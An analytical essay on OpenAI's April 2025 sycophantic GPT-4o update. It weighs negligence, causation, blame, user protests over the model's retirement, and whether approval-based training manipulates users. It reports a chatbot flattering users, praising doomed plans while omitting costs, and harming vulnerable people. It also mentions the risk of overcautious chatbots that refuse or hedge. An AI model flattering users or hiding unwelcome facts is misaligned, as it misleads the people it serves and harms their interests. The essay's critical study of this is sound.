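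Liability can still frighten the people who train the programs, though. A developer that might have to pay for bad encouragement could train its model to refuse personal questions or hedge every answer, and users would lose frank advice they wanted. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' interests, but only to argue that those interests would not justify a subjective standard for software. The risk of overcautious chatbots bears more on how much care to demand than on whether to demand it, since a reasonable developer would also consider what users lose when a model becomes evasive.

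For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. They say its designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly, update the system as problems appear, and warn users of special risks, although a warning does not excuse a poor design. If the same duties apply to flattery, a developer that adds users' ratings to its training should check what behavior those ratings reward. OpenAI's record on warnings is also poor. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. The man with the shop could not have known that the chatbot had become more likely to agree with him.

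*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. These factors might matter where a system has persistently pursued a goal and formed its own strategy. Ayres and Balkin's approach is simpler for a flattering chatbot, because nobody has to decide whether the flattery was a strategy.

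### How much a precaution must prevent

Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Mukherji gives the example of changing the batteries in a smoke detector. A fire is unlikely, but batteries are cheap and a fire could be terrible.

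Suppose that a company has 500 million users, that delaying a launch for sycophancy tests would cost it $10 million, and that each serious harm, such as a breakdown that puts someone in hospital, counts as a $100,000 loss. A hundred such harms add up to $10 million, so the company owes its users the delay if the delay would prevent more than 100 of them, or more than one for every 5 million users.

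The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Cost of delay | Loss per harm | Harms needed to justify the delay | Rate among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100,000 | 100 | 1 in 5 million |
| Each harm is a death, valued at $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | 1 | 1 in 500 million |
| Each harm is a wasted $1,000 | $10 million | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
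| The tests have a one-in-five chance of preventing the harms | $10 million | $100,000 | 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Each user also loses 10 cents' worth of improvements | $60 million | $100,000 | 600 | About 1 in 830,000 |

The last row shows why a large number of users does not automatically favour caution. Tiny risks add up across 500 million people, but so do tiny benefits, and a delay that deprives each user of 10 cents' worth of better answers is a loss of $50 million in total. But a company can reuse a test. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If a $10 million test served five launches, each launch's share would be $2 million, and preventing 20 serious harms would cover that share.

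Nobody can measure risks this small directly. In a trial with a million users, a harm that affects one person in 5 million would most likely not appear. The OpenAI and MIT study, with 981 participants, was too small to detect such a harm, and so is a small A/B test. A developer has to estimate the probability of harm from what it knows about the model, what clinicians say about vulnerable people, and reports from users. The argument for testing therefore depends less on knowing the risk than on the test costing little compared with the harm that could occur.

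The formula also does not account for who is harmed and who benefits. On the first set of figures, a company could save $10 million by letting 99 people have breakdowns, and none of the 99 would share in the saving. Mukherji offers no such formula for moral judgements and says that people must weigh the morally relevant facts in context. That seems right, but the calculation still helps identify precautions so cheap that a company has no excuse for omitting them.

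### The missing test and the safer design

OpenAI seems to have failed to take reasonable care when it launched the model without testing for sycophancy. Researchers had known how to test for it since 2022, and the company's own rules prohibited flattery. But a model could pass an early test of whether it echoed users' opinions and still praise the idea of a cafe that serves soggy cereal.

A critic therefore has to show that a reasonable test would have caught this particular flattery. The evidence suggests it would have, since OpenAI's testers sensed something was off just by talking to the model, and the public noticed the flattery almost at once. Asking the model to assess a few dozen foolish business plans might have been enough to expose it.

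A sycophancy test would have prevented harm only if OpenAI had acted on the result. In the spring of 2025 the company had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches, and it might have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way. It could then argue that the missing test made no difference because it would have launched anyway, but launching despite a poor score would also have been a failure to take reasonable care.

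OpenAI added sycophancy tests after the rollback, which makes it hard to claim that testing was impractical. It does not prove that launching without them was unreasonable, since careful people also learn from accidents. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions whose answers would reveal more. They include whether a company has checked its training data for rewards for agreement, how it keeps accuracy separate from user satisfaction during training, and whether it has run A/B tests to measure how sycophancy affects growth. A company that ran such tests but never measured the effect on users would have a weak claim to have been careful.

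Ayres and Balkin prefer a comparison with defective design, which focuses on the product itself. Testing doesn't settle whether a model is defective, since an untested model may turn out to be safe and a thoroughly tested one may not. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the danger the alternative would have removed against its drawbacks, including expense and any loss of usefulness. Some courts have begun to hear such claims about algorithms, and *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) mentions one against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that survived an early attempt to dismiss it.

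In the shop example, the developer chooses how much weight to give approval, and cutting that weight from 1.0 to 0.5 gets the man an honest answer. Whether this is a reasonable alternative depends partly on whether the pleasure of being flattered counts as one of the product's benefits. If it does, the safer design removes a real benefit; otherwise, the developer gives up very little.

A claimant would also have to propose a design that was better for the product as a whole, not just one that would have answered his own question correctly. A model trained with a weight of 0.5 would still flatter him about his poem, and a weight low enough to prevent that might discard useful feedback on other subjects. How well other training signals would have done is a separate empirical question.

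The obvious alternative to the April version was the one ChatGPT users already had. It was available, cheap and less sycophantic, although Altman complained about that one too. A court comparing the two would find the newer one more dangerous, but might still have to decide whether the older one was safe enough.

### Causation and the 0.07% figure

Even a badly designed model may not have caused a particular person's loss. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about hopeless business plans, and 100 would go ahead after honest answers but 150 after flattering ones. The flattery has caused 50 people to start doomed businesses, but each of the 150 has only a one-in-three chance of being among them. A civil court normally requires claimants to show that the breach more likely than not caused their loss. On these numbers alone, all 150 would lose their cases, even though the developer harmed 50 of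 them.

Transcripts can help a court distinguish users who were swayed by a chatbot from those who had already decided. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using the stored record of a conversation as the main evidence for dividing fault between users and developers. A transcript might show that the man was wavering until the chatbot praised him, or that he had already signed the lease. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses a man who told his Replika companion that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he tried. He was also mentally ill and had the plan before the chatbot encouraged him.

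A developer may also say that nobody could have foreseen what its model would do. Krook traces the "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot predict or control machines that learn. *Acting with AI* accepts that language models make the legal test of foreseeability hard to apply, and that foreseeing harm in general does not settle how to divide the fault. But *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a company should not escape responsibility merely because the exact route to an injury was novel or obscure. This argument is persuasive in the case of flattery, since a developer can expect a model to encourage bad plans without predicting the exact words of its praise.

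OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania measures prevalence, which is the share of people who show a condition during a given period, whatever caused it. Critics sometimes treat the estimate as a count of people whom ChatGPT had harmed, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that such symptoms are "universally present in human societies".

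To estimate the harm caused, researchers would need to know what share of the same people would have shown signs without ChatGPT, or with a less flattering version. That share can't be determined from OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. If it were also 0.07%, the chatbot would have added no cases. If it were 0.06%, the chatbot would have added cases among 0.01% of 800 million users, or 80,000 people. If it were 0.08%, the chatbot would have reduced the number of cases.

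The count is also uncertain. OpenAI says that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares the task to screening for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. The test would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI does not say how often its system is wrong. The estimate also dates from October 2025, when GPT-5 was already the default model, so it is weak evidence about the version launched in April. And it leaves out people who lost their savings or their marriages without showing any sign of psychosis.

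OpenAI published another figure that is closer to what a claimant needs. Clinicians who reviewed difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This figure compares the models' responses and still does not measure what happened to anyone afterwards, but it does show that a model's behaviour towards vulnerable people depends on choices its developer can change.

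The prevalence figure affects how careful OpenAI should be, because a developer that knows roughly how many of its users may be losing touch with reality can no longer treat them as too rare to plan for. OpenAI seems to agree, because when it published the estimate, it also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

### Whether an oversight deserves blame

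Some philosophers doubt that carelessness alone makes anyone blameworthy. In *The Problem with Negligence*, King (2009) describes Nate, who is groggy and distracted as he backs his car out of his driveway. He hits a child he has not seen and breaks the child's leg. Most people would blame him. But Nate did not want or expect the injury, and he did not knowingly ignore the danger. King thinks responsibility normally requires some conscious state that connects a person with what he did, and Nate has none.

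King argues that Nate's fault can't be traced to an earlier choice, as people do with drunk drivers who chose to drink while they were still sober, because Nate never chose to be distracted. King also objects to the Strawsonian view that the inattention reveals indifference to other people, because one lapse is weak evidence of anybody's attitude, and Nate may have been a model driver until that morning. A husband who habitually forgets to consider his wife's interests is different, because the habit reveals how little they matter to him.

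King then compares Nate with Lenny, who is distracted by a film at a party and treads on a friend's hand. People tend to excuse Lenny because he did it inadvertently. Nate also acted inadvertently, and King argues that causing a worse injury cannot make someone responsible who otherwise would not be. He concludes that neither man is responsible for the harm he caused.

If King is right, a careless company might still have to pay. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues in *The Innocence of Negligence* (2016) that, unless someone can explain how inadvertent injuries are culpable, lawyers should admit that negligence is a form of strict liability, which makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. An old case about a driver who failed to see a mule gives her view some support. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, on one reading the driver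 would have been liable even if he had watched the road as carefully as the law required. Strict liability might satisfy users with medical bills, but it would not satisfy critics who think the company did something shameful.

George Sher rejects the assumption behind King's argument. In *Who Knew?* (2009) he calls it the "searchlight view" because it limits people's responsibility to what the searchlight of their consciousness picks out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses his example of Joliet, who shoots her son because she misses something about her situation that she should have seen. Sher proposes, roughly, that someone can be responsible for a wrong she did not notice if her evidence should have alerted her and her failure to notice came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her who she is.

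This proposal fits companies well, because much of what a company notices depends on what it is set up to measure. OpenAI's launch process did not measure flattery. In *Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility* (2011), Matthew Talbert worries that Sher may have justified only a fairly superficial kind of responsibility. We can attribute a man's clumsiness to his makeup without resenting him for it. But a company's launch process is less like clumsiness, because its managers can rewrite it.

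Shiffrin (2016), in *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, goes further and treats culpable negligence as a serious wrong even apart from its consequences. In Mukherji's presentation of her account, negligent people often fail to take care because another aim has crowded out the one that should have guided them. For example, a professor in a hurry arranges to meet a student, does not write down the time, and forgets. She never decided to miss the meeting, but she cared more about getting where she was going than about making sure she would remember. Similarly, the aim of pleasing users can crowd out concern for what is good for them when a developer has a precise daily measure of the first and only a tester's uneasy feeling about the second.

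Mukherji thinks that Shiffrin is too hard on individuals but right about powerful institutions. The professor may have just received terrible news, or may have a poor memory that she cannot help. A large company has more information than any individual, can pay people to interpret it, and can spread the cost of precautions widely. It can also change its own habits more easily. Mukherji therefore asks whether a "reasonably virtuous institution" would have foreseen and prevented the harm. She imagines a maker of self-driving cars whose workers are afraid to say that the software misses an obstacle, because fixing it would delay the launch. OpenAI did better in one respect, since its testers spoke up, but its managers gave more weight to good numbers.

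Craig Agule objects to this sort of argument. He says that if someone knowingly chose the bad habits, the fault is recklessness, and if nobody did, there is nothing to trace the blame back to. Mukherji replies that failing to build habits that would reveal a danger differs from going ahead after seeing it. Her reply allows for blame even where nobody can prove recklessness.

King's argument may not cover OpenAI. He applies it only to people who never considered the risk, and he says that this definition of negligence is partly his own stipulation. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch, so they more likely considered the danger and judged it too small to justify a delay. If they had poor grounds for that judgment, their fault was less serious than recklessness but more serious than Nate's inattention.

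Ferzan (2010), in *Shining the Light on Negligence*, asks why people judge factual and moral mistakes so differently. Someone who unreasonably believes a gun is unloaded seems less wicked than someone who believes murder is permissible. A developer that thought people liked a model because it was useful made a factual mistake, which is how OpenAI describes its own error. Thinking flattery was harmless as long as people enjoyed it would be a worse fault, because it is a mistake about what the developer owed them.

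### Bad reasons without injury

Suppose the man opens his shop because the chatbot praised his courage, and then a popular restaurant opens next door. His takings double, and he never learns that the plan was bad. He has suffered no damage, so he has no claim in negligence. On Klenk's view, he may still have been manipulated, because his reasons do not explain the praise.

Shiffrin would say that the developer might still have been morally negligent, because it left too much to luck. Mukherji supports this with an example from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford. A shipowner has doubts about an old vessel, talks himself out of them because repairs would be expensive, and sends it to sea full of passengers. Clifford holds that he is just as guilty if the ship arrives safely. By the same reasoning, a developer that launched an untested model in April 2025 was as careless towards the users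 who came to no harm as towards any who were harmed.

But this still makes the fault depend on the risk of injury. Suppose a chatbot flatters people only about poems that they will never show to anyone. Their risk is negligible, so the developer has nothing to guard against. The developer has still built a chatbot that tells them whatever they enjoy hearing, and Klenk's complaint applies fully.

A critic could count a dishonest answer as a small harm in itself. If that harm came to two cents for each of 500 million users, the total would be $10 million, enough to match the assumed cost of the delay even if no user had a breakdown. But many people like being flattered. If the harm is measured by what a user would pay to avoid it, it would be negative for these people, and a developer could use Hand's formula to argue for more flattery. The critic can reply that people are entitled to an honest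 answer whether or not they would pay for one, but then the complaint rests on that entitlement rather than on the cost of the harm.

The duties of a trustee or a financial adviser come closer to what Klenk has in mind, because they concern whose interests guide the advice. Ayres and Balkin say that a company that uses AI for such work must give its clients the highest care. An adviser who praises a plan in order to keep a client's business betrays that client even if the plan succeeds. This duty might well cover a chatbot that people consult about leases and savings, but it would be much harder to argue that the same chatbot owes a trustee's loyalty to someone who wants an opinion on a poem.

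## The defence that using approval is reasonable and the failures were honest mistakes

OpenAI's executives describe ChatGPT as a tool that adults choose, and they take people's continued use as proof that it is useful to them. This role differs from that of a trustee, who has to put a client's interests first even when the client would enjoy something else more. The eight states that sued the company in October 2026 reject the executives' account. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The company's statements, its executives' interviews and its court filings together form a reply.

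### Approval as evidence of usefulness

In August 2025 OpenAI told users that its goals were "aligned with yours". It argued that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The reminders presumably reduced use a little, so they are some evidence against the states' claim that OpenAI wants people to be dependent.

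The case for thumbs ratings is simpler. OpenAI wrote after the April failure that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A user whose code won't run, or whose letter to a landlord came out too angry, knows about the fault before any hired rater could. A developer that discarded this information would be ignoring reasons its users had bothered to report.

That is a good argument for reading complaints, but a weaker one for rewarding praise. People may like an answer because it solved their problem or because it made them feel clever, and the thumbs-up looks the same in both cases. A thumbs-down can mislead too, since a business owner who is told that his rent will exceed his takings may press it because he didn't want to know.

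Approval can also be good evidence of helpfulness before training and poor evidence after it. In an invented example, a model gives 100 helpful answers and 100 unhelpful ones, and users like 80 of the helpful answers and 30 of the unhelpful ones. About 73% of the 110 liked answers are helpful, so a developer who rewards liked answers will mostly reward helpful ones. Now suppose that training teaches the model to flatter, and users come to like 80 of the unhelpful answers as well. The number of liked answers rises to 160, but only half of them are helpful, the same share as among all the answers, so approval no longer helps the developer identify the helpful ones.

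Return visits have a similar weakness. OpenAI argues that people who get help will come back, but return visits are good evidence of help only if people who come back have usually been helped. The study it ran with MIT gives some reason to doubt this, since the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. The problem is worse when bad advice takes a long time to show. The man with the shop may return every day for advice about shelves and signs, and discover only after a year of paying rent that the first answer he got was bad. Until then, he would have counted as a success in monthly retention figures. OpenAI has promised to measure usefulness over a longer period, but it did not explain how.

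### Treating adults like adults

During the dispute over Replika, some OpenAI staff argued that adults should be free to do as they wanted. Altman has since turned this into a slogan, "treat adult users like adults". In an August 2025 post quoted in Storyboard18's *AI dangers*, he called user freedom "a core principle". In October he used the slogan to explain why ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its policy to the way society handles R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

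A company that withholds what people ask for because it thinks it knows better may also be giving their reasons too little weight. Many users of GPT-4o made this complaint against OpenAI.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post with 10,000 upvotes. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose GPT-4o again. Within days, Altman promised to bring it back.

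*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from nine days that month. About 27% described an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Users also objected to losing the choice of model. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who pulls away a child's plate and announces what the child wants. Lai argues that the forced removal helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights. The study could measure only associations, though, and the posts came from 381 accounts.

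On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced the model's final retirement, about two weeks before it took effect. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning to demonstrate at the company's headquarters, and the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers both removals using 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and many gave two.

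| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

Among the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. These figures are provisional, because Wu used a language model to classify the posts and had only done preliminary checks on its accuracy. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go also had little reason to use the hashtag. Still, the figures suggest that many protesters wanted an explanation from OpenAI as well as access to the model.

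In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped two later models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On this account, the company did not disregard the protesters' reasons but considered them and decided against them.

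The percentage could still represent many people. OpenAI did not say how many users it was counting, but 0.1% of 800 million would be 800,000. The company had treated a smaller share, the 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as too many to ignore. And if OpenAI officials also retired the model because its harms were hard to contain, as the Wall Street Journal reported, the company withheld a reason that users might have wanted to dispute. The protesters' complaint is strongest on this point, because treating people as adults includes telling them why the model was retired.

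### Momentary and considered choices

Altman distinguishes respecting adults from giving them whatever they like at the time. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, he wrote that respecting them would sometimes include pushing back to make sure they were getting "what they really want". Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes his worry about people who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". The words in brackets let users define their own well-being, so pushing back need not mean imposing the company's values.

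People can therefore choose things in the moment that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. One rough test is whether they would still approve of an answer if they knew why the model gave it and what it had left out. The man with the shop would probably take back his thumbs-up if he learned that the chatbot had left out the rent because he wouldn't enjoy hearing about it. But a woman who wants encouragement for a private poem might know that the praise is generous and still want it.

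By this test the protests are much better evidence of what people want than a thumbs-up. Many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for a long time, had tried its successor, and could say what they missed. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. It also suggests that attachment research supports reading the protests as grief rather than as a rational judgement of the new model's abilities.

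The origin of an attachment matters if approval training helped to produce it, because the developer would then be using an effect of the training to justify the training. Yet people also become loyal to friends who are good company, and nobody thinks that makes their loyalty worthless. An attachment should count for less when it depends on something the user doesn't know, for example that the model praises everybody's ideas equally. Some of the protesters' reasons, such as a disrupted business or too little notice, would hold even if they had felt no attachment. A company that dismissed all of these reasons as symptoms would be showing the disregard that its critics allege. Wu found that 13% of the posts with demands objected to portrayals of users as addicted, delusional or otherwise not worth hearing.

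Still, the protests don't justify the way OpenAI used approval in April 2025. The protesters wanted to choose a model whose manner they knew. In an October post that Defector reproduces, Altman offered something similar, a more humanlike personality "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". Someone who picks a friendly personality from a menu knows what they are choosing, but training the default model on everybody's ratings also changes the answers of people who have chosen nothing, and in April OpenAI had not told them about it in advance. A chatbot can also be friendly without agreeing with the user, and can still point out practical problems such as paying the rent.

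OpenAI has sometimes overridden users' choices too. Wu reports that in September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen another model. The switching was paternalistic and angered people who had asked for GPT-4o, but it is also some evidence that OpenAI would accept users' disapproval to make conversations safer.

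### Honest mistakes and public complaints

OpenAI presents the April launch as a misjudgement by people who were trying to help and thought they had "all the right ingredients" for catching problems. Besides the new sycophancy tests, it promised an optional testing phase in which users could comment on some models before launch. In June Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that colleagues told him afterwards how much it mattered. By August the company had consulted more than 90 physicians on how to evaluate difficult conversations.

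This defence is fairly persuasive against the charge that OpenAI acted in bad faith at the launch. It is much weaker against negligence, because careless people are usually honest. It also doesn't cover the months after the rollback, when OpenAI knew what had gone wrong.

Some critics doubt that the corrections show concern for users. Psychiatric Times (2025) asked whether to trust Altman's promises to make ChatGPT safe for psychiatric patients or to judge OpenAI by its past actions. The doubt is reasonable, because complaints are also a sort of approval signal. A company that only followed its users' reactions would have withdrawn the April update and restored GPT-4o in August.

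Waiting for complaints also misses some of the people most at risk. People who believed the April version's praise had no reason to complain, unlike those who found it absurd and said so immediately. A developer that corrects only the flattery that annoys people will therefore leave convincing flattery in place.

Corrections that nobody outside the company had demanded would be better evidence of concern. The study with MIT began months before the April failure. Heidecke gave his presentation two months before the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. But OpenAI already had a reputation to repair when he gave it, so this evidence is mixed. People can also act out of concern for users and for their reputation at the same time, and a new safeguard protects users whichever motive produced it. The motive matters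 mainly for predicting what the company will do about a harm that gets no publicity.

Thirty legal complaints from people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI officials responsible for public relations overruled safety staff who wanted to report the alleged attacker's account to the police. In Aspen Public Radio's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026), Kwon calls it "completely untrue" that public relations played a part. The claims are unproven and don't concern how OpenAI trains its models, so for now they add little to this question.

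OpenAI's answer to the Raine family fits poorly with its earlier apology. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot. It pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

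A defendant may dispute causation, and lawyers commonly plead every defence they can, but it is hard to see how the use was unforeseeable. In May 2025 OpenAI had said that it checked its models' answers about suicide before launch, and the referrals suggest that it had prepared the chatbot for such conversations. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The suit involves much more than flattery, so OpenAI's answer does not disprove its account of the April launch, but it does weaken the impression that the company takes responsibility for how people use its product.

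### Pressure from competitors

Competition comes up more in OpenAI's internal messages, such as Turley's "Code Orange", than in its public defence. In public, Altman has presented OpenAI as the company that resists competitive pressure. He predicted in an interview that some firms would make "Japanese anime sex bots" because they thought they had found something that worked, and added, "You will not see us do that." Barchart says he was referring to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Nolan notes that xAI and other rivals had already introduced more sexually explicit chatbots when OpenAI announced its own plans for erotica.

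The argument from competition is that if one developer stopped training on approval, its chatbot would become less pleasant and some users would leave for a rival whose chatbot flatters them. Those users would still get the flattery, and the more careful developer would have less money and influence.

The argument doesn't show that acting alone is pointless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people use the careful developer's chatbot and 20 of them leave. Those 20 are no better off, but the other 80 get more honest answers. The developer's restraint would achieve nothing only if nearly everyone left, and the public evidence on how many would leave is limited. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, though people who had already switched to another company's chatbot were less likely to be posting. By January 2026 the vast majority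 of ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2, but OpenAI had worked on the personality of its newer models by then, so this doesn't show that users will accept a blunt model.

Even if restraint is expensive, the cost may not excuse a company that gives in to competitive pressure. A bank clerk who opens the safe for an armed robber has an excuse, because nobody could fairly ask her to refuse. But it is fair to ask OpenAI to risk losing customers, because it had 800 million weekly users and was aiming to increase its daily users by 5%. OpenAI's own choices also add to the pressure on its rivals.

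Competition may still reduce the blame. OpenAI needs billions of dollars from investors to pay for staff, chips and data centres, and it can't stop other firms from training on approval. A rule that applied to every developer would protect users without putting any one developer at a disadvantage, so some responsibility falls on those who could make such a rule. But competition reduces the blame only for choices where the alternative would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It may partly explain why OpenAI gave approval more weight than it otherwise would have. It also explains why the company was in a hurry, but it is a poor reason for launching without a sycophancy test or for not telling users that the model's manner was about to change, since neither precaution would have driven many people to a rival.

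### What the defence establishes

The defence defeats the simplest version of the charge, that training on approval in itself disregards users' reasons. A developer that gave approval no weight would have trouble learning that users found its chatbot's answers confusing, rude or useless. It would also be deciding for adults what they ought to want. In the shop example, a developer that gives approval a weight of 0.5, and checks that the man still hears about his rent, takes account of what users like without letting it override their reasons.

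The dispute is about how much weight approval gets, what safeguards would catch the model when it starts to flatter users, and whether managers act on a warning when the approval figures look good. The presence of a thumbs-up signal in the reward isn't enough to prove the critics' case. OpenAI was already using other signals in April 2025, so pointing to them isn't enough to answer the critics either.

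## Whether a careless company manipulates its users or only releases a product that does

Suppose a company gives approval too much weight, and its chatbot praises the courage of the man with the shop but doesn't mention the rent. Critics may agree that something manipulative has happened but disagree about who did it. Perhaps the company manipulated him, using the model as its instrument. Perhaps the model manipulated him, and the company is to blame for releasing it. Or perhaps nobody manipulated him, and the company carelessly exposed him to a bad influence, as a landlord might expose tenants to a faulty boiler.

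This distinction affects which users have a complaint. A company that was only careless could point out that most of its users came to no harm. But if it manipulated them, even those who suffered no loss can complain about how it treated them.

### The company as manipulator

Imagine a restaurant owner who keeps the waiters with the highest tips and lets the others go. After a year, every waiter flatters the customers. The owner never asked for flattery and may not have noticed it, but his rule is a large part of why his customers hear so much of it. A company that trains a chatbot on approval selects the chatbot's behavior in a similar way. Klenk holds that influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the method used. Here, the company's aim of winning approval seems to explain the method instead.

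How much a filter for approval explains depends on whether it only selects models or also changes them. If a restaurant owner only dismisses waiters who earn small tips, the tips explain why flatterers work there but not why any one of them flatters, since each may have flattered before being hired. If he also pays a bonus for every large tip, and blunt waiters start to flatter, the tips explain their flattery too. A/B tests are like the dismissals, because the company chooses among finished models, while reinforcement learning is like the bonuses, because it changes the model. OpenAI used approval in both ways in April 2025. If approval did produce the flattery, the company's aim helps explain both why the model flattered people and why that model was released.

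In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk suggests that people who create software may be using it as their method of influence, so manipulation could have several layers. To find out what the creators intend, he would examine their business model, stated aims and actions. The business model is only a rough guide, since a publisher can fund a newspaper through advertising and still want to inform its readers.

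Manipulators often work on people they will never meet, so a company could manipulate its users even though it never addresses any particular one. In one of Klenk's examples, an advertising manager makes video clips about a detergent's superior cleaning power, for which there is no evidence. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although the manager knows none of the buyers.

But the manager has seen the clips, whereas the company has not seen the chatbot's answer to the man and, before training, may not know which style people will like most. Whether the company manipulated him depends on whether its method is telling this man that he is brave, which it did not choose, or offering him a chatbot trained until people like it, which it did. Klenk would probably accept the second, broader description, because he blames the person who runs an automated A/B test and never asks how the winning design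 works.

The broader description also makes the restaurant owner a manipulator, along with anyone else who rewards sales without asking how the staff achieve them. A critic who shows that OpenAI manipulated people in this sense has therefore shown less than people usually mean by "manipulation."

Klenk's definition also requires a manipulator to aim at a particular behaviour. OpenAI wanted its users to like ChatGPT's answers and come back, and it had no interest in whether anyone signed a lease. So the company may have manipulated the man into returning to the chatbot, but not into signing the lease, which was a further consequence. He can still blame the company for the lease if he can show that it foresaw such losses or was careless about them.

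OpenAI could reply that it rewarded approval because it believed that people like answers that help them. That belief is not enough on Klenk's account. He describes a school board that rearranges the food in its cafeterias so that pupils will eat more healthily. The board cares about the pupils' reasons but doesn't choose a method that shows the pupils those reasons, so Klenk says it manipulates them. A company that rewards pleasing answers because it thinks they are good for people is in the same position as the board. It has a better reply if it also rewards correct answers, since a correct answer about rent shows the man a reason. OpenAI did reward correctness, but the verdict still depends partly on how much weight it gave each reward, which it has not published.

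### What a manipulator has to intend

Other philosophers require more of a manipulator's state of mind, though not a scheme. In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), whose title uses the legal term for a guilty state of mind, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only intend to get someone to do something and be reckless about how she does it. She need not intend to mislead anyone.

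A company that trains on approval has the first part of this state of mind, because it intends people to like its answers and return. Whether it has the second part depends on what it knew. If recklessness requires awareness of a risk, as it does in criminal law, Baron's account fits OpenAI's decision to keep the March version for months better than it fits the April launch, because OpenAI had already seen the flattery when it decided to keep that version.

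Baron had earlier described manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in how much, how and for what ends a person tries to influence others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she placed the person who holds back useful advice, or lets a drunk guest drive home, at the opposite extreme. The chatbot's answer to the man has both faults, since it works on his feelings and keeps useful advice from him. But the encyclopedia casts doubt on whether excess is enough to define manipulation. Someone who keeps pressing good arguments on a friend who has asked her to stop is trying too hard to influence him, but she isn't manipulating him.

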